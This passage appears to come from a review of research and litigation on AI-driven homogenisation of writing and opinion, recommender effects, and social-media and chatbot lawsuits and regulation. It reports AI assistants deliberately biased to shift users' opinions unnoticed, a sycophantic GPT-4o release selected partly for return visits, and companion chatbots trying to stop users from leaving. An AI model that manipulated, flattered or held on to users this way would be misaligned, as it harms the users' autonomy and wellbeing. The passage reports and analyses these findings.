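The finding has held up fairly well. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed the stories with three other embedding models and found the effect with each, at 0.29 to 0.50 SD. The AI-assisted stories were longer, which can distort the measure. When they controlled for length with one of the three models, the effect fell to 0.21 SD and was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

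### Indian writers and American suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether AI also reduces differences between cultures. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

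Average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards the Americans' unaided style (0.22 SD) more than they moved Americans' writing towards the Indians' (0.12 SD). The first food the software suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival it suggested was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention sweets and family gatherings but leave out the worship that unaided writers described.

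The emails converged too, although the task gave people little reason to mention food or festivals. A program trained to tell Indian from American writers correctly classified 83% of the emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. But the researchers compared thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

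### Assistants with opinions

Suggestions can also change what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an AI assistant set up to argue for one side were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. Their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction.

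*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that warnings about bias made little difference. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted.

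In both studies the researchers deliberately biased the assistants, so the results don't show how biased commercial assistants are. Opinions across a country would converge only if most people used assistants with the same bias. If two popular assistants had opposite biases, their users' opinions would diverge.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for convergence outside the laboratory. They collected about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They scored how complex the writing in each text was and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month.

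The variation shrank in all three collections after the release, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The amount of AI-written text in one period helped to predict later variation among the stories and abstracts, but not among the news articles.

The researchers also had three AI models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The polishing mostly preserved the meaning but typically cut the variation in complexity, with significant reductions of 21% to 50%. Software was also worse at guessing the writer's age, politics and personality from the polished texts.

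Other apparent evidence of convergence has turned out to result from an error. An earlier study by Fengming Liu found that conservatives' comments in a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release. But the embedding model gave long comments higher similarity scores than short ones, whatever they were about. The average length of conservatives' comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped falling, and this levelling off appeared in the analysis as convergence.

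To demonstrate the error, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length. This removed any real trend in content but still reproduced 81% of the original effect. When they compared only comments of similar length, the effect disappeared. They found the same false effect on two technical help sites, where answers had grown longer. Left-wing and right-wing Reddit users did become more alike, but between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT.

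Sourati and colleagues measured complexity instead of distance between embeddings, so this error doesn't directly undermine their result. However, *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites estimates that AI helped write about 38% of posts on question-and-answer and blogging platforms but under 3% on Reddit. If the share was as low among the Reddit stories, AI-written text can explain little of the decline there.

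### Whether people have changed their own words

When a text contains more of the words that ChatGPT overuses, the writer may have picked them up or ChatGPT may have written the text. Detectors can identify text that is largely machine-written, but they are less reliable when a person and a machine wrote it together. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people's own language has changed, because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text.

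Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that software had classified as spontaneous conversation. For each word that ChatGPT overuses, they estimated how common it would have been without ChatGPT by tracking words that had followed a similar trend but that ChatGPT doesn't overuse. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

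By early 2026, "delve" was 15% less common than expected. People had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than expected. The rise of "delve" was much smaller in a general sample of podcasts, at 9%, and sports podcasts showed no rise.

The same team tested whether talking to a chatbot was enough to change people's vocabulary. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked to a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

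People pick up each other's words in much the same way, but they talk to many different people, whereas millions talk to the same few chatbots. However, saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't mean someone has lost an idea, and the experiment took place within a single session.

### Voice and emotional tone

People seem to lose more of their own voice when they hand over more of the writing to AI. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an AI model. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those written without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. Heavy users were also 69% more likely than people without AI to take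 a neutral position. But people chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may have cared less about the essay or had weaker opinions to begin with.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021, along with experts' comments and the students' own revisions, and asked three AI models to revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which made the writing less personal. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, they sometimes changed a student's conclusion.

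The AI revisions contained more emotional language, not less, with positive words up by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. AI editing therefore doesn't simply drain emotion from writing. Chen and Chen found that it mainly removes hostility and rudeness. They had AI models polish messages that people had already rated, then tested how well software could recover the original ratings. After polishing by a model that changed 36% of the text, the software kept this much of its accuracy:

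| What the software judged | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 42% |
| Politeness | 67% |
| Emotional intensity | 93% |
| Empathy | 95% |

A model that changed only 10% of the text removed almost none of these signals. Recipients may welcome fewer insults, but a moderator who relies on such software could miss the angriest users. People might still sense hostility that the software missed. This is evidence that the text was altered, not that anyone's emotions were dulled.

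### Recommendations that narrow or widen choice

Whether recommender systems appear to make people's choices more alike depends partly on what researchers compare them with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates what Netflix subscribers would watch under different systems, using a model checked against a randomised experiment. Replacing the current system with a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing much less varied. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and add hardly any variety.

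David Holtz and colleagues ran a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations increased listening. Each person's range narrowed, but listeners became less like one another, the reverse of what happened to the four readers. Whether the recommendations appear to reduce variety therefore depends on whether variety is measured within each person's listening or across the whole population.

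Personalised recommendations can spread people's choices more widely than a bestseller list because they match obscure items with the few people who want them. But they may concentrate choices compared with people finding things for themselves, especially if the software keeps learning from behaviour it has already influenced, as in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues. The effect also depends on the type of product. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), recommenders sharply widened the range of items each person chose with data from the music service Last.fm, but changed it only mildly with data from Amazon. This may be because trying a new song is easier than buying a new product.

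### What engagement optimisation has to do with it

The Netflix result is evidence against a simple link between engagement and conformity, since the more engaging system was also the more varied one. Chatbots could make writing more alike for reasons unrelated to holding people's attention. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) points out that training data over-represent some languages and cultures, and that models learn to favour likely continuations over unusual ones.

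Developers then tune models on people's preferences, which can narrow the output further. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and a share $p$ of raters prefer A. Under the standard method, the odds of A after tuning are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If 60% of raters prefer A and $\beta = 1$, the model will give A 60% of the time. If $\beta = 0.1$, it will give A about 98% of the time, and the answer that 40% of people preferred will almost disappear. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that this kind of tuning can favour the majority's choice far beyond its actual popularity.

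Raters also tend to prefer typical text, even when choosing between equally correct answers, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced the loss of variety to preference tuning. When the questions in one test were asked repeatedly after tuning, 40% to 79% of them got answers that all meant the same thing.

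A charity with no interest in how long people used its chatbot could make it equally repetitive by tuning it this way. Engagement optimisation could increase the repetition when a company trains on users' approval, because the majority's taste would dominate that training too. But these studies can't show how much engagement optimisation contributes, because they didn't compare a model tuned for engagement with an otherwise identical one tuned for quality.

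### Restoring variety

Asking a chatbot to be more original has a limited effect. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that collections of AI-written texts add new content more slowly than human ones, even when researchers vary the prompts or settings. Switching between models may not help much either, because they often have the same tendencies. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), researchers asked six models from three families for words as unrelated to each other as possible, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common answers in every family.

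Each model's ten most-used words made up about 25% of its output on average. The researchers cut this to about 15% by adjusting the models' internal weights. On tasks that required sentences or paragraphs, the same method reduced repetition and similarity between models by only about 2% to 6%. *Diverse Preference Learning* describes a way to change the tuning itself, so that developers can control variety separately from how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. This method produced more varied stories without lowering their quality.

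Companies may be able to reduce this convergence without a new model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by generating 300 plots from ten different AI personas. Offering writers these plots countered the convergence, which suggests that much of the problem came from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions. A writing app could assign its users different personas, although with a million users and ten personas, 100,000 people would still share each one.

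## Court records, company documents and regulators' findings

Lawsuits can reveal tests and plans that companies would otherwise keep private. In the United States, a plaintiff's lawyers can make a company hand over emails, research and planning documents, and can question its executives under oath. This is often the only way to learn what a company knew about a feature and why it kept the feature.

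But lawyers choose the most damaging pages from a vast number of company documents, and a blunt email may express only one employee's opinion. A trial may also concern one person, and nobody can observe how that person would have grown up without Instagram. Jurors in a civil case need only think a claim more likely true than not. That standard is too low for science, because almost half of the results accepted at a 51% chance of being right would be wrong.

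### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*, she blamed infinite scroll, personalised recommendations, autoplay, likes and push notifications for compulsive use that contributed to depression, anxiety, body-image difficulties and self-harm. She also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but both settled before trial.

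Her lawyers targeted the apps' design because Section 230, a federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen, according to Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Design and content are hard to separate, because infinite scroll won't keep people on a feed they find dull. An experimenter can change the scrolling and keep the posts the same, but the jury had to judge from a single childhood in which she was exposed to both.

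The companies argued that K.G.M.'s problems had mainly other causes, including divorce and verbal abuse in her family and difficulties at school, MLex reports. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube relied more on its usage records, which showed that she had averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, since it launched in 2020. Those records are a strong reply to the complaint about YouTube's infinite scroll, but they don't address autoplay on ordinary videos, which she had been watching for years before Shorts existed.

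Jurors only had to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M., even if social media wasn't the main cause of her illness. If a girl's home life would have made her moderately depressed anyway, and Instagram made her severely depressed, her family could be the larger cause and Instagram still a substantial factor. Much of the evidence about K.G.M.'s family was therefore compatible with a verdict in her favour.

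On 25 March, after 40 hours of deliberation, ten of the 12 jurors sided with her, one more than the law required. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million) and 30% to YouTube ($1.8 million). The 70% is Meta's share of the blame relative to YouTube's, not an estimate of how much of her depression Instagram caused.

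On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set aside the verdict. She found "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms regardless of the content K.G.M. had viewed, and reached a similar conclusion about YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. On such a request, a judge decides only whether the evidence could reasonably support the verdict, not whether the jury was right.

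Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". It also argues that K.G.M.'s case improperly sidestepped Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech. If an appeal court agrees with the second argument, it could reverse the verdict without deciding whether Instagram harmed her.

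### What Meta's executives told the jury

K.G.M.'s lawyers used internal documents to argue that Meta wanted children on its apps as early as possible. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes one from 2018, which said that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens", although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Another, from 2020, showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. The documents are good evidence that staff saw commercial value in young children, but weaker evidence that any particular feature kept them coming back, because an 11-year-old whose classmates are all on an app may keep returning whatever its feed looks like.

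The jury also saw "milestones" in which Meta projected that daily Instagram use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to the Daily Journal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputed that these were targets and testified that he wasn't trying to maximise the time people spend, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Even if the milestones were only forecasts, employees had a reason to treat them as goals if they knew that managers would compare results against them.

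Zuckerberg mainly argued that Meta gains nothing from bad experiences, because people who have them will leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this argument can fail because an impulsive user may keep scrolling long after the feed has stopped being worth the time.

Newsday (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, avoided calling anyone clinically addicted but said that "problematic use" definitely happens, and defined it as spending more time on Instagram than one feels good about. That definition is broad enough to include people who merely wish they had spent the time on something else. Experts have no agreed definition of social media addiction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the verdict can't be used to estimate how many people have it.

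The testimony about beauty filters was more specific. Experts hired by Meta had said that face-altering filters contributed to body-image problems among girls. Zuckerberg thought it would be paternalistic to remove them, so Meta let people use the filters but didn't recommend them. The record doesn't show how much difference removing them would have made.

### Experiments the companies kept to themselves

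TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had spent 60 minutes on the app in a day. Their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents in a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in October 2024. TikTok judged the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust.

The 1.4% fall is much smaller than the 16% fall in Allcott and colleagues' trial of time limits. The adults in that trial chose their own limits, and most couldn't override them immediately, whereas teenagers on TikTok could enter a passcode and carry on. This suggests that a limit is effective only if users want it or can't easily dismiss it.

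The Kentucky case also shows how lawyers can overstate a finding. TikTok had found that people form a habit after about 260 videos. The state's investigators pointed out that some videos last only eight seconds, so 260 of them would take under 35 minutes, and concluded that an average user was likely to become addicted in that time. But a habit is not an addiction, and most people don't watch 260 eight-second videos in a row. TikTok accused the state of cherry-picking quotations and taking outdated documents out of context.

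Meta ran its own deactivation study with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to a court filing by American school districts that Reuters covered in November 2025. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the result. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, and staff had worried that negative press about the company had influenced participants' answers.

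That worry was reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation experiment, including the one Meta and outside academics ran later in 2020, which also found a small improvement. The unpublished study therefore adds more to our knowledge of Meta's conduct than of Facebook's effects.

Teenagers had told Instagram that like counts made them anxious. But when the company tested hiding the counts, in what it called Project Daisy, overall measures of wellbeing did not change, according to leaked internal slides that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021. The research companies keep private can include more than evidence of harm, since this result gave Instagram a reason to doubt that a popular remedy would work.

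### Test cases that ended in settlements

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case whose outcome is supposed to help both sides value thousands of similar claims. More than 3,000 cases are in the same Californian proceeding and a similar number are in federal court, according to Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*

The second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two girls aged 16 and 18, who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive use that began in childhood. TikTok and YouTube settled with both girls weeks beforehand. Meta settled with the second girl on 30 October, after jury selection had begun (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026).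 The terms are confidential.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that test cases are meant to work as a statistical sample, and that settlements remove data from it. Settlements can also bias the remaining sample. If plaintiffs would win five of ten test cases, and the companies could identify and settle those five, juries would reject the other five and the claims as a whole would look hopeless.

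Companies may also settle cases they would win. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks they have decent defences on causation, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her. But he thinks they also fear a massive verdict from an unsympathetic jury. A settlement is therefore poor evidence of whether a product caused harm.

### Meta's settlement with the states

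A much larger case, brought against Meta by state attorneys general, ended in a settlement in August 2026. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The two sides announced the agreement eight days after the trial began, and a federal judge entered it as a court order the same day. Meta denies the allegations and admits no wrongdoing.

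Published figures for the payment range from about $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that went through the order and its exhibits, found payments of up to $16.68 billion to the states over ten years, $75 million for their costs, and $459 million to resolve separate complaints about Facebook users' data. The total is $17.21 billion, of which $12.19 billion is guaranteed. Meta (2026) gave the figure of about $18 billion and counted Texas among the participating states. The order doesn't include Texas, which may explain part of the gap.

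Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion or so only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent restrictions and the most profitable of them must make comparable payments. The restrictions on Meta would then tighten to a limit of one hour a day on each app and a block from 10pm to 7am.

The table sets the main terms for under-18s beside tests of similar measures. Nearly all the participants in those tests were adults.

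| Term for under-18s | What tests of similar measures found |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, unless a parent lifts the limit | Adults who set their own limits used the apps 22 minutes less a day |
| No access to feeds from midnight to 6am, unless a parent allows it | Adults who blocked mobile internet for two weeks slept slightly longer |
| No notifications from 10pm to 7am, and most muted in school hours | Three batches a day made adults feel more in control, but having none made them anxious |
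| A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | A pop-up after 15 minutes stopped people faster than subtler interruptions |
| Like counts hidden, unless a parent allows them | Instagram's own test found no change in overall wellbeing |
| An option to turn off autoplay | Netflix viewers without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than a control group |
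| An option to use a chronological feed of accounts they follow | Adults given a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram |

The order only makes it optional to turn off autoplay or switch to a chronological feed, although these changes have some of the best evidence for reducing use. If one teenager in ten chose the chronological feed and spent 20 minutes less a day on Instagram as a result, average use would fall by two minutes. Meta must offer the feed to new teenage users within ten days of identifying them and again every 90 days, without favouring either answer. Parents can also impose both settings, but it is unknown how many will. About half of the Netflix viewers who lost autoplay planned to turn it back on.

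The two-hour limit is stricter than anything in the trials, because a teenager can't remove it without a parent. It will affect only heavy users. In the large American study of children that Nagata and colleagues analysed, average use of all social media was 73 minutes a day after three years. A girl who spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram and can't stop when she means to would never reach the limit, though she would still get the pauses.

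Teenagers who do reach the limit can switch to other apps. Meta itself says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another", which fits the finding that adults who quit Instagram spent essentially all the freed time on other apps. Teenagers can also stay on Instagram, because messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit. PPC Land points out that the video exemption gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos.

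Accounts of the settlement differ on infinite scroll. The order doesn't require Meta to remove it, and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, named it among the features left untouched. Two related measures may explain some of the confusion, because they interrupt scrolling without giving the feed an end. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the pauses as a way to reduce "mindless" use, and Meta says that teenagers who turn off autoplay will have to tap or swipe to see more.

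Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to make most other product changes. Because Florida isn't part of the agreement, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and mood there with changes in participating states, much as economists compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. They would have to account for Florida's own laws and for whether Meta applies the changes everywhere. The two months between the deadlines might also let them estimate the effect of the earlier measures separately, though that is a short time.

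The best data may stay private, because an independent auditor will receive figures on how the pauses affect teenagers who average more than 60 or 90 minutes a day, but the public will see only a summary of each report. Meta also announced an independent research foundation that would receive data from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the order, so the states may be unable to enforce that promise.

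### Chatbots: launch decisions and lawsuits

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 is unusual because the company published it without a court order. The company admitted that none of the tests it used to approve a launch had measured sycophancy. It has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when its metrics are good.

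In November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, The New York Times reported that, of the versions OpenAI compared, the one it released had made users more likely to come back each day. If this is right, OpenAI selected for return visits as well as approval. The newspaper also reported an internal goal, set in October 2025, to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Neither report shows how much harm the flattering version did in the few days it was available.

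Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, blaming its chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to draw children into intense relationships. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

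The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They later alleged that the company had weakened ChatGPT's safeguards to keep users talking. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it. The same month, other plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against the company in California, four of them over deaths by suicide.

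Chatbot cases have an advantage over cases about feeds because a transcript preserves every reply. A court can see whether a chatbot encouraged someone to confide in it instead of in their family. But the transcript doesn't show what that person would have done without the chatbot, and a dangerous reply may come from a failed safeguard unrelated to engagement. To link such a reply to engagement, plaintiffs would need records showing that OpenAI or Character.AI chose a training signal or a version of its model because it increased use, and that this choice made dangerous replies more likely.

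### What regulators have found and now require

Regulators in the European Union can act without proving that an app made anyone ill, because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. In preliminary findings on 6 February 2026, the European Commission concluded that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

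The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the company's own test of its prompt. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings false and said it would contest them. Preliminary findings are a formal accusation that the company can answer. Only a final decision can lead to a fine, which can be up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission issued similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July, naming the same four features, according to PPC Land.

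The Commission's demand goes further than the American settlement, which leaves infinite scroll in place. It would also protect adults. But it rests on less direct evidence, since the experiment that came closest to testing infinite scroll also disabled other features. Australia's age limit on accounts does not require deciding which feature causes harm.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

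An earlier version of the Californian bill would have required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding users unpredictably or encouraging them to use the service more. Legislators removed that requirement, so the law as passed regulates warnings and emergencies more than engagement optimisation. A reminder every three hours seems unlikely to change much, because participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to a chatbot for only 5 to 10 minutes a day, and some of them still became more attached to it while liking it less.

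China's internet regulator addressed design more directly in draft rules on humanlike AI published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to get a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The ban on design goals would be hard to enforce unless regulators could see companies' internal plans.

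The draft also required companion services to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and not to obstruct them from leaving. An inspector could check this by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times and reading the replies. De Freitas and colleagues did this with five popular apps and found attempts to keep the user from leaving in 37% of cases.
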